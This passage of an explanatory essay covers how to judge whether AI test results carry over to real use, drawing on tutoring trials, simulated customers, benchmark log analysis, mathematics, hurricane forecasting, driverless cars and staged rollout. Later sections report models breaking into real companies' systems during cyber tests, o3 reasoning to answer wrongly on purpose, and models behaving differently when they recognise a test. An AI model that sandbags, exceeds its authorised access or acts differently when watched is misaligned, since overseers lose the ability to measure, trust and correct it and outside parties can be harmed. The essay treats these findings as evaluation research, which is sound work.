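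Oreopoulos and Low also describe two earlier experiments with very different results. In one, Harvard physics students learned about twice as much from an AI tutor built for their course as from a well-designed class, as measured by a test taken immediately afterwards. In the other, high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on exams taken without it. A version restricted to tutoring avoided that harm.

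These trials differ in country, students' age, software and outcome, so we can't conclude that a teacher's involvement explains their different results. Experiments that vary only the guidance have produced conflicting findings. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews one in which 95 students revised construction engineering. Those who used AI with a structured way of prompting gained 0.86 standard deviations, and those who used it without guidance gained 0.09. In another, 572 students had a short lesson in Esperanto, and AI made no clear difference with or without guidance. A school can't use an AI tutor's score on mathematics problems alone to predict whether it will help students.

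### Which findings will go out of date

Defenders of AI reasonably reply that these trials test old models and inexperienced users. The Oxford trial used models from 2024, and METR's ten returning programmers went from slower to apparently faster with AI within a year, although the intervals for the two estimates overlap slightly. The reply is more convincing when the model caused the problem than when the problem came from how people used it.

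| Finding | What it mostly concerns | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers rejected most of the AI's suggestions | The model | A better model |
| Small changes in wording changed the medical advice | The model | A better model |
| People left out facts that mattered | The interaction | A chatbot that asks first |
| Pupils made mistakes and didn't ask for help | The interaction | A tutor that offers help unprompted |
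| Programmers believed they were faster when they were slower | People's judgement | Timing the work |

Findings about how people use a system can also go out of date when companies redesign their products. Khan Academy, for example, has since made its tutor start by itself during practice. A higher benchmark score is no evidence that a problem with how people use the system has gone away. The shop can rerun a test of the model's answers after every update, and repeat the trial with people when the design, the users or the tasks change.

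Faster trials also help. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes short trials of a science tutor in British schools. The measured gain was 0.33 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.48. But 31% of the pupils never took the final test, and more dropped out of the group without the tutor, so some of the gain may reflect differences between the pupils who stayed in each group.

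### When simulated users can stand in for people

Developers often have one language model play the customer while another plays the agent. This is cheap enough to repeat thousands of times, but a simulated customer may not behave like a real one, just as a simulated floor may not behave like a real floor.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address, order number and date all at once, where a person might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". Only 1% of one simulator's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. Describing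 human habits to one simulator, to make it more lifelike, made it less realistic overall.

The automatic grader was a second source of error. People considered the agent successful in 71% of the conversations the grader marked as failures, and at best partly successful in a third of those it marked as passes. The people weren't always right, since a customer who can't see the database may believe a change went through when it didn't.

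Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent succeeded 31% of the time when Americans played the customer, on tasks it had failed five times out of five with a simulated customer. On tasks it had passed three times out of five, it succeeded only 39% of the time with Americans. Some of this discrepancy would appear whoever played the customer, because five runs are very few. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time.

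Their other results don't have this problem. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The agent completed 51% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulator's predictions were also less accurate for the second group. A shop that tested only with simulated customers would probably miss such a difference.

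Both studies are about how often one agent succeeds, so they don't show whether simulated users can rank different agents correctly. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) provides a little evidence that simulated users can. It trained an agent on simulated patients and compared it with the untrained version in 120 text consultations. The trained agent did better, but 32 psychiatrists played the patients, and a psychiatrist may describe symptoms more helpfully than a patient would.

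Simulated users are therefore good enough for finding faults, for training, and for discarding clearly weaker versions. They can also replace real users for comparing agents, once someone has checked on a smaller set of tasks that the agents rank in the same order with real users. The shop still needs to test with real customers before it can claim that 60% of them will get their problem solved.

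### Designing the trial

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for trials of this kind. For the shop's chat assistant, the main choices are these:

- **Participants.** The shop should use customers who really have a problem, including those who write badly or give up early. Its own staff know too well what to tell the assistant.
- **Comparison.** The control group should get whatever customers would otherwise use, such as the help page. If the shop wants to know whether the assistant beats a human adviser, it needs a third group.
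- **Unit.** The shop can randomise individual customers, but staff who share tips have to be randomised as teams. This costs precision. The Sierra Leone trial had a margin of error of 0.23 standard deviations because it randomised 48 classes. The same number of pupils, randomised one by one, would have given a margin of about 0.1.
- **Compliance.** Some control customers will ask a chatbot of their own, and some of the others will ignore the assistant. The shop should record both but compare the groups as originally assigned, since people who choose to use an assistant differ from those who don't.
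- **Version.** Keeping one version of the model throughout makes it clear what the trial tested. Google let its model change partway through, as it would in any classroom, so that result is about using Gemini in lessons rather than about one version of it.
- **Outcome.** "The customer received the correct refund within 14 days" is better than a satisfaction score. If the aim is for people to learn something, they should also take a test later without the AI.
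- **Size.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, the shop needs about 390 customers in each group by the usual statistical standard. The guidelines recommend a stricter one for new claims, which takes about 650. Comparing many systems takes far more people. *StudentBench* (2026) compared 13 AI tutors by how much their students learned, and among the 285 strongest mathematics students it couldn't tell the tutors apart.

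The shop should also keep the conversations. If the refund rate is 53%, the conversations will show how many customers never mentioned their country, how many got a wrong answer, and how many got the right answer but didn't act on it.

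## Recognise when test results carry over in full or understate ability

The shop's conversations might also show that the assistant failed some customers only because the order database was down that afternoon. Tests can have similar faults, which make a system look worse than it is. The modular robot found objects slightly more often in real homes than in the simulator, and robot arms nearly always scored lower in the SIMPLER simulator than in reality. Routinely cutting every test score by a third would have given the wrong answer in both cases. Nor is it cautious for a government that wants to know whether a model could help criminals, because it could lead the government to underestimate the danger.

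### Failures that belong to the test

A score records that an agent failed but not why. *Log analysis* is the systematic study of what an agent received, did and produced, and it can separate the agent's failures from the test's. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected examples from several evaluators:

- On some benchmarks, at least half of the failed tasks involved errors in using tools. Adding a missing tool often raised performance by more than 10%.
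- A scoring bug in one set of software tasks led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.
- Some models refuse a task or stop without explanation, and the grader counts this as a failure.
- When a test has a time limit, a slightly more efficient agent can score much higher simply because it finishes.

Whether such a failure misleads depends on what we infer from it. If the shop's agent would refuse the same request from a customer, the refusal is a real failure for the shop, but it is not evidence that the model couldn't have done the work.

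Kirgis and colleagues then examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent serves a simulated airline customer and must follow a written policy. They measured the share of tasks that an agent would get right five times out of five. They looked for tasks that almost no agent solved, and for tasks that better agents failed more often than weaker ones, which suggests a wrong answer key. Language models then read each record and the official answer, without seeing the grade, and judged whether the agent deserved to pass. The researchers checked the results by hand.

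Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the official answer contradicted the policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without the faulty tasks, the average score of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The models must therefore have averaged only about 1.6% on the faulty half, so those tasks showed almost nothing about their ability. The 40% may slightly overstate that ability, because a search that starts from failures will miss faults that let bad work pass.

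The same records also showed a weakness that the score did not reflect. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. The same test can therefore understate how well agents handle ordinary requests and overstate how well they would handle pushy customers.

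### More attempts and larger budgets

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of fixing a certain bug on each independent try. It has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries (1 − 0.7⁵), but only a 0.2% chance of succeeding all five times (0.3⁵). If software tests can identify a correct fix, a software team can let the agent try five times and expect the 83% success rate. A customer using a chat assistant may get only one reply, so the one-attempt score is the right measure in that case.

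Testers also limit how many *tokens* an agent may process in one attempt. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a security company, raised their limits on hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rates kept rising up to 50 million tokens, the most that AISI allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed more than 10 million. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older models did.

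Each doubling of the budget *B* added about the same number of percentage points:

success ≈ *a* + *b* log₂ *B*.

AISI gives the example of a model that might score 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, so *b*, the gain per doubling, is about 5.4 points. Gaining another 5.4 points would mean raising the budget to 100 million tokens, and 5.4 more would mean raising it to 200 million. Progress soon gets expensive, but the runs at AISI's limit cost only about $10 each on average. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, going from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the operator needed no special skill.

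A fixed token budget lowers scores most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A larger budget also raises a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated rate. For an 80% success rate on AISI's hacking tasks, the horizon of the best models was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

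Extra tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. It also notes that METR's results suggest smaller gains on some software tasks. The shop could expect a larger budget to help with the tax bug, but probably not with deciding whether customers want gift wrapping.

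The shop should test at the budget it will pay for. Irregular suggests calculating the *cost per success*, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small to finish anything, falls as more attempts succeed, and rises again once extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. A government assessing the danger from a model should use the largest budget an attacker could afford. If the success rate is still rising at that budget, the government should treat it as a lower bound.

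### From olympiad problems to open ones

In mathematics, AI went from school contests to research in little more than a year. In 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's model worked without tools in two 4.5-hour sessions, and former medallists graded its written proofs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medals revealed little about progress, because the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. With no problem of intermediate difficulty, the contest couldn't show how far the models' ability exceeded what the five problems required.

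In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by research mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) points out that such problems need complete arguments in specialised fields, and that answers are hard to check without an expert. By August the company had addressed this difficulty by using Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten open problems, each with a Lean proof. Finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens in total.

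The main release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, break down the results, from which the approximate numbers follow:

| | Problems | Share of those tried |
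|---|---|---|
| Tried | about 4,000 | 100% |
| Solved or advanced | 372 | 9% |
| Solved in full | about 234 | 6% |
| Solved in special cases | about 100 | 2.5% |

About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. Lean checks whether a proof establishes the statement in the code, but somebody still has to check that this is the statement in the paper. For example, a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 theorems with code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem at all. The code for one paper on a conjecture from 1960 proves only a corollary.

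The papers without Lean code depend on human readers to catch errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that paper. Leech and colleagues count another 14 that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

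Ability carried over from contests to research because a proof has to meet the same standard in both. An olympiad grader and a journal referee both reject an argument with a gap in it. A selection diagram would therefore mark a difference in the problems, since research problems are harder and may have no solution of the expected kind, but not in the scoring rule. The success rate didn't carry over, as it was 83% at the olympiad and 9% on the open problems, even counting partial results. Different models were used in the two settings, so this is evidence that a way of building models carried over, as with AlphaZero, rather than a bridging study of one system.

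A 9% success rate is still very useful when people can recognise the successes. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. At a 9% success rate, each of the 372 results took about 11 attempts on average. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, that is some 32 hours per result, which is little for an open problem. But an agent that resolved 9% of the shop's complaints would be a nuisance if a programmer had to read all its changes to find the good ones.

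The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that the release is evidence of anything broader. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026), he writes that the system could be a step towards general intelligence, or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where computers can check the answers. He complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the failure rate, and the figure of 4,000 partly answers that. His doubt is still justified, because proving more theorems would not show how well the model performs on tasks that don't involve proofs.

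### Forecasts of past storms and live ones

A hurricane forecast gives the position and strength of a storm at set times over the next few days. To score it, people measure the distance between the predicted centre and where observers later found the storm. They can do this for a storm from years ago, by giving the model only the data from before the forecast, or for one still at sea. Both cases use the same kind of observations for scoring.

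Google DeepMind published its hurricane model in *Nature* in August 2026. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Results on past storms always leave some doubt, because developers know how those storms ended and may have tuned the model to fit them, which they can't do with storms that haven't formed yet.

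The model also did well in the live season. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared its forecasts up to 6 September with the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center. DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better, with errors up to 30% smaller at five days, and predicted their strength about as well. This was a demanding comparison, because the official forecasters had been using AI models themselves since June 2025.

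The two comparisons have different baselines, earlier models in one and official forecasts in the other, so they can't show whether the model's lead stayed the same size. Part of one season is also a small sample. Successive forecasts of one storm tend to be wrong in the same direction, so a hundred forecasts of five storms provide much less evidence than a hundred independent trials. But the results are good evidence that the model kept an advantage in live use.

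This transfer had an unusual advantage, because a storm doesn't react to the forecast, while the shop's customers react to what an assistant tells them. A better forecast saves lives only if officials issue the right warnings and residents act on them. The distance between a storm's predicted and actual positions doesn't measure whether that happens.

### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

Accidents during cybersecurity tests have provided evidence that test performance can carry over to real systems. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, as Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Meta and Google also confirmed that their models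 had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to reports by CNN and The Indian Express.

These incidents prove that the skills the tests measured can also work on systems that nobody had prepared as an exercise. This isn't very surprising, because a practice network can run the same software as a company, and that software responds in the same way to the same commands. The incidents don't provide a success rate, because the public heard about the systems that the models entered, but there is no matching count of those they failed to enter. They also don't show how the models would perform against a well-defended organisation whose security staff were looking for them.

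Another Anthropic model shows how ability can carry over unevenly within one field. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and offered it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

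One likely reason is that exploiting a known flaw is easier to score than finding new ones. An attempt to exploit a flaw either works or fails, while the value of finding flaws depends on how many are serious, how many are already known, and how many false alarms somebody has to read through. A list of a thousand possible flaws could make a software company safer, or it could take up a month of its engineers' time without improving security.

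### What the successful transfers leave unproved

In all three fields, something outside the model determined whether it had succeeded, and the same rule applied in the test and in the world. Whether a proof has a gap, where a storm is and whether a computer is locked don't depend on anyone's taste. This condition is much narrower than requiring a test to look realistic. An olympiad looks very little like a mathematician's working life, and a simulated customer can look quite lifelike and still give misleading results.

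In all three fields, someone other than the model also chose the goal. OpenAI gave its model the 4,000 problems, and a forecaster's question is the same every day. None of the results shows that a model can decide which theorem is worth proving, and models still do badly at that sort of judgement. The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the October release partly because "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes this with little sympathy in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). He knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas would find some. Understanding them is a further step that the proof checker can't measure.

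### When the model recognises the test

Claims about conduct are also harder to test because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose an agent deletes customer records in 2% of the jobs it believes are real, and never when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see deletions in only 0.2% of runs. If it believes all its work at the shop is real, it will delete records in 2% of jobs there, ten times the rate seen in testing. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 0.2% estimate more precise but would not reveal the higher rate.

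This problem affects tests of ability less, since recognising a test doesn't enable a model to prove a theorem that is beyond it. Failures are harder to interpret, though, because a model can fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Kirgis and colleagues cite a record in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions, and concluded that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". In another case, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly, and neither case could have been detected from the score alone.

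The problem seems to be growing. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra found more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). Testers usually learn of this from the model's written reasoning, so they will miss cases where the model recognises a test without mentioning it.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model's conduct look better. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It might be more careful in the world if it took the simulation for a harmless exercise, or less careful if it suspected that someone was checking its conduct. The frequency of attacks doesn't show which is true.

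Anthropic's incidents involved the opposite mistake, because the models had been told their surroundings weren't real when they were. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that the surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Their belief that they were in a test may explain some of the recklessness, but the systems they entered still belonged to real companies. If a model behaves well only when it thinks the consequences are real, its good behaviour also depends on recognising when they are.

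The shop can make the test more like deployment by letting the agent work on real complaints while other software holds every deletion until a programmer approves it. The agent then has fewer signs that it is being tested, although it may notice that its deletions never take effect immediately. The programmers will also see what it tries to do before any customer loses a record.

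## Estimate real performance from few real trials

Suppose the programmers hold the agent's deletions for approval on 300 real complaints, and it never tries to delete a record that the shop needs. If the agent makes this mistake in a share *p* of jobs, independently each time, the chance of *n* clean jobs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual standard is to exclude any *p* that would make such a record less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

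*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

So 300 jobs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 1%. If the shop handles 20,000 complaints a year, it could still lose records in up to 200 of them. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and the shop would then need about 474 jobs in total, with no second failure, to bring the limit back to 1%.

The bound also assumes that the jobs are independent. If the 300 complaints were 30 groups of ten near-copies, and the agent always treated near-copies alike, the shop would effectively have only 30 trials, and the bound would be about 10%.

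Small samples are much better at refuting a claim of high reliability than at supporting one. An agent that really succeeds 90% of the time has only about a 1 in 600 chance of failing five or more of its first ten jobs, so the shop could stop after a start like that.

### Long jobs and repeated questions

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete only 37% of jobs that take 100 steps (0.99¹⁰⁰), if one mistake ruins the job and the mistakes are independent. To complete 95% of them, it could make only one mistake in about 2,000 steps. Establishing that would take about 5,800 steps without a mistake, which is as many as in 58 jobs, so testing the steps one at a time saves no work.

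Real agents can do better than this because they sometimes notice their mistakes. An agent that repairs nine out of ten mistakes completes about 90% of the jobs. More jobs also succeed if mistakes cluster. If the average is still one mistake per hundred steps, but all the mistakes fall in a tenth of the jobs, the other nine tenths succeed.

Humanity's First Exam, a set of simple questions from Google, gives an idea of how much real mistakes cluster. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that a model gets credit for a family only if it answers each variant correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and earned credit for 92.4% of the families. If its mistakes were independent, it would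 have earned credit for only about 70% (0.978¹⁶), so they must be concentrated in a few families, where it goes wrong repeatedly.

Asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer removes scattered mistakes but not repeated ones. If a user knows which kinds of question cause the repeated mistakes, they can send those questions to a person.

The 92.4% is probably too low for everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five older models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal. Claude Fable 5.2 earned credit for only 73.7% of the families, although it had beaten GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points on Epoch AI's office tasks. A buyer who needs consistent office work has to test for it by repeating office tasks, because a model's consistency at reading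 pictures can differ from its consistency at office work.

### Driverless cars

Road deaths are a hard case for the 3/*n* bound because they are so rare per mile. In 2013, the US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

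That is the most favourable case. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale. They also pointed out that safety becomes harder to measure as the cars improve.

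Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, now runs driverless taxis and has covered almost exactly the distance in that calculation. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo publishes how many fewer crashes they had than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, from which these approximate counts follow:

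| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag went off | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

If we allow for chance but take the human figures as exact, the reduction in injury crashes is probably between 79% and 85%, while the reduction in serious ones could be anywhere from 85% to 99% because it is based on only three crashes.

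We still can't tell from this record whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, so even if Waymo's cars had caused none, the evidence would fall just short of the 95% standard. Waymo doesn't compare fatal crashes separately, because it considers the mileage too small.

The company did this analysis itself, but it used legally required crash reports and peer-reviewed methods. One doubtful step was raising the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that aren't reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%, so the cars' advantage on these streets doesn't depend on it.

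These results may not apply in other places. The figures leave out freeways, and the cities have no appreciable snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The advantage also varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, presumably because a human driver can still run into the back of a Waymo. The benefit should therefore be smaller in a city with few intersections and many rear-end crashes, and reweighting the figures by that city's mix of crash types would give a rough estimate of how much smaller.

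To learn about deaths sooner, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. The simulated car avoided every crash when Waymo's software replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when the software replaced the other driver. The results are encouraging, but nobody can stage the same crashes on a real street to check the simulator. People can make that check for tasks where failure would do less harm.

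### Correct many simulated trials with a few real ones

*Prediction-powered inference* is a way to combine a large number of cheap, possibly wrong results with a few reliable ones. Astronomers, for example, can have a program classify a huge number of galaxies as spiral or not, have people classify a few of the same galaxies, and use the comparison to correct the program's total. For a robot, the cheap results come from a simulator, and the reliable ones come from *paired trials*, in which the robot attempts the same task in the simulator and in reality. The estimate is

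real success rate ≈ simulated average + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated trials. In 100 paired trials, each run both in simulation and in the real world, it succeeds 88% of the time in simulation and 70% in reality. The simulator therefore overestimates success by 18 points, and the corrected estimate is 90 − 18 = 72%. This is higher than the 70% measured directly because the 100 paired tasks were slightly harder than average in simulation.

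Whether the estimate is also more precise depends on how the individual pairs came out. Two simulators could both produce the figures above:

| Out of 100 pairs | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 66 | 69 |
| Success only in the simulator | 22 | 19 |
| Success only in reality | 4 | 1 |
| Failure in both | 8 | 11 |
| Corrected estimate | 72% | 72% |
| Margin of error | 9.4 points | 8.0 points |

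The 100 real trials alone would give a margin of 9.0 points. Simulator A therefore makes the estimate slightly less precise, despite its 10,000 trials, while simulator B improves it about as much as 25 more real trials would.

To see why, give each pair a difference of +1 if the robot succeeded only in reality, −1 if it succeeded only in the simulator, and 0 otherwise. With simulator A, 26 pairs have a difference other than zero, and the variance of the differences is 0.26 − 0.18² ≈ 0.228. The margin of error is

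1.96 × √(0.228/100 + 0.09/10,000) ≈ 9.4 points.

The first term matters much more than the second, which comes from the 10,000 simulated trials and is so small that running a million would have no visible effect. The variance of the real results alone is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so a simulator adds precision only if the variance of the differences is lower than that. With simulator B, it is about 0.168.

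A simulator adds precision only when it predicts which individual trials will succeed. Its average error does no harm because the pairs can be used to correct it. If tasks were scored out of 100 and a simulator always gave 18 points too many, a handful of pairs would correct it perfectly. But a simulator that passed every attempt would leave the margin at 9.0 points, the same as with the real trials alone. The correlation studies in robotics mostly test whether a simulator ranks whole policies correctly, which it can do without predicting individual trials.

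The easily collected results can come from software tests instead of a simulator. The shop could run tests on 10,000 of the agent's changes and have programmers judge 100 of those changes.

### What this saves on a real robot

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tried the method on a robot arm that picks things up and puts them down. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. In one experiment, the policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they wanted to know how well it would handle the other objects.

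They paired 60 real objects with their simulated copies and added up to 700 other simulated objects. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the 90% confidence interval for the success rate narrowed from 18.7 percentage points to 16. Matching that precision with real trials alone would have taken over 25% more trials. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was over 20%.

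In the second experiment, the arm picked objects up from four starting positions, one of which was hard both in reality and in the simulator. When Badithela and colleagues left that position out, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator no longer helped. Its results separated the hard position from the easy ones but didn't predict which objects would cause trouble at the easy ones. A team can avoid wasting effort by running a few dozen paired real and simulated trials first, then building thousands of simulated scenes only if the paired results match well enough.

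Part of the mismatch comes from chance rather than from a bad simulator. A real arm can succeed and then fail from what looks like the same starting position. To reduce the effect of chance, the team gave the policy the same random numbers in simulation and on the real arm, and averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions for each real run. This made the simulated result a better predictor of the real one without requiring any extra real trials.

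Statisticians can also give a poor simulator less weight. If each of simulator A's results counted 0.42 times as much, its margin would fall from 9.4 points to about 8.6. But they have to estimate the right weight from the same few pairs. In Badithela and colleagues' tests, a method that does this gave narrow ranges that contained the true value less often than they should have, and running more simulations could make this worse. Badithela and colleagues' own method guarantees that its ranges contain the true value at least as often as stated, even with few pairs.

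That guarantee requires the paired tasks and the extra simulated ones to come from the same mix. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this, because they took their extra objects from an existing library of 3D models, after removing kinds that had no real counterpart. In the invented example, we read the difference between 90% and 88% as a sign that the pairs were unusually hard. If the 10,000 simulated tasks were instead an easier kind, adding 2 points would be a mistake.

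### Run silently, then release in stages

Before letting the agent act, the shop can have it record what it would do about every live complaint while the staff handle the complaints as usual. This tests the agent on the shop's actual mix of tasks at no risk to customers. Suppose the agent and the staff reach the same decision on 940 of 1,000 refund requests. A programmer then needs to read closely only the 60 disagreements, some of which will turn out to be the staff's mistakes, plus a sample of the 940 in case the agent and the staff were both wrong.

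Silent running works best for single decisions. If the agent would have asked the customer a question, nobody learns what the customer would have answered, so everything after that point is guesswork. Developers of driverless cars have the same difficulty when a test driver takes over. Kalra and Paddock describe how these developers work out afterwards what the car would have done without the driver, and whether it would have crashed.

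Eventually the agent has to act, and the shop can limit the damage by releasing it in stages. One possible plan sets the number of jobs without a serious mistake that the agent must complete before it moves on:

| Stage | Clean jobs required | Failure rates excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | 300 | Above 1% |
| Acts only with a programmer's approval | 1,000 | Above 0.3% |
| Acts alone on small refunds | 3,000 | Above 0.1% |

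An agent with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing the first stage and almost no chance of passing the second. If it did reach customers, it would make its first serious mistake after 100 jobs on average, and the shop would stop there.

If the shop restarts the count after each failure, an agent that fails 1% of the time will eventually complete 300 jobs in a row without a failure, after about 1,900 jobs on average. Restarting makes sense only if somebody has found and fixed the cause of the failure, because the shop is then testing a different agent.

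Waymo enters new cities in a similar way. Its cars first drive with a specialist on board, then without one for employees only, then for people who have signed up, and finally for everyone. In Houston, more than 100,000 people who had signed up rode between February and August 2026, before the service opened to all. Waymo was also about to begin driverless tests on Dallas freeways before offering those routes to the public.

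Staged release is partly a compromise between the risks of releasing driverless cars too late and too early. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that cars released early might improve faster and save more lives overall, but that a crash by an unready car could cause a backlash that stops the industry. Small stages let the cars gain experience while few people are exposed to them.

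Conditions still differ from one stage to the next. People who sign up for a new service are probably more patient with it than those who don't, and 3,000 correct small refunds are weak evidence that a system will handle large ones correctly, because large refunds attract more fraud.

### When conditions change or people adapt

All these methods estimate how a system does on the kind of jobs sampled. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* how much more testing it takes to cover several settings at once. If the settings have nothing in common, the number of trials grows in proportion to the number of settings, so five unrelated cities need about five times as much testing as one. If they overlap, testers can reuse results, and the number of trials needed depends on how well a single mix of tests covers them all.

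For a rough idea of that cost, suppose snow makes up 1% of a car's test miles but 50% of its miles in a new city. The few snowy test miles then have to count for half of the forecast. The required mileage rises by a factor of up to

0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99 ≈ 25.

With no snow at all in the test, the first term is infinite, and no amount of driving in Phoenix will do.

Rules that must hold every time are even harder to verify. A system's faults can all lie in a tiny set of cases that nobody tries, as KataGo's did with its rings. Wu and colleagues prove that testers who see only a system's answers can't in general distinguish such a system from a perfect one, unless they know something about how it works inside. The 3/*n* bound applies to ordinary customers, but not to a fraudster looking for the fault. To guarantee that the agent never deletes customer records, the shop should withhold the password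 needed to delete them.

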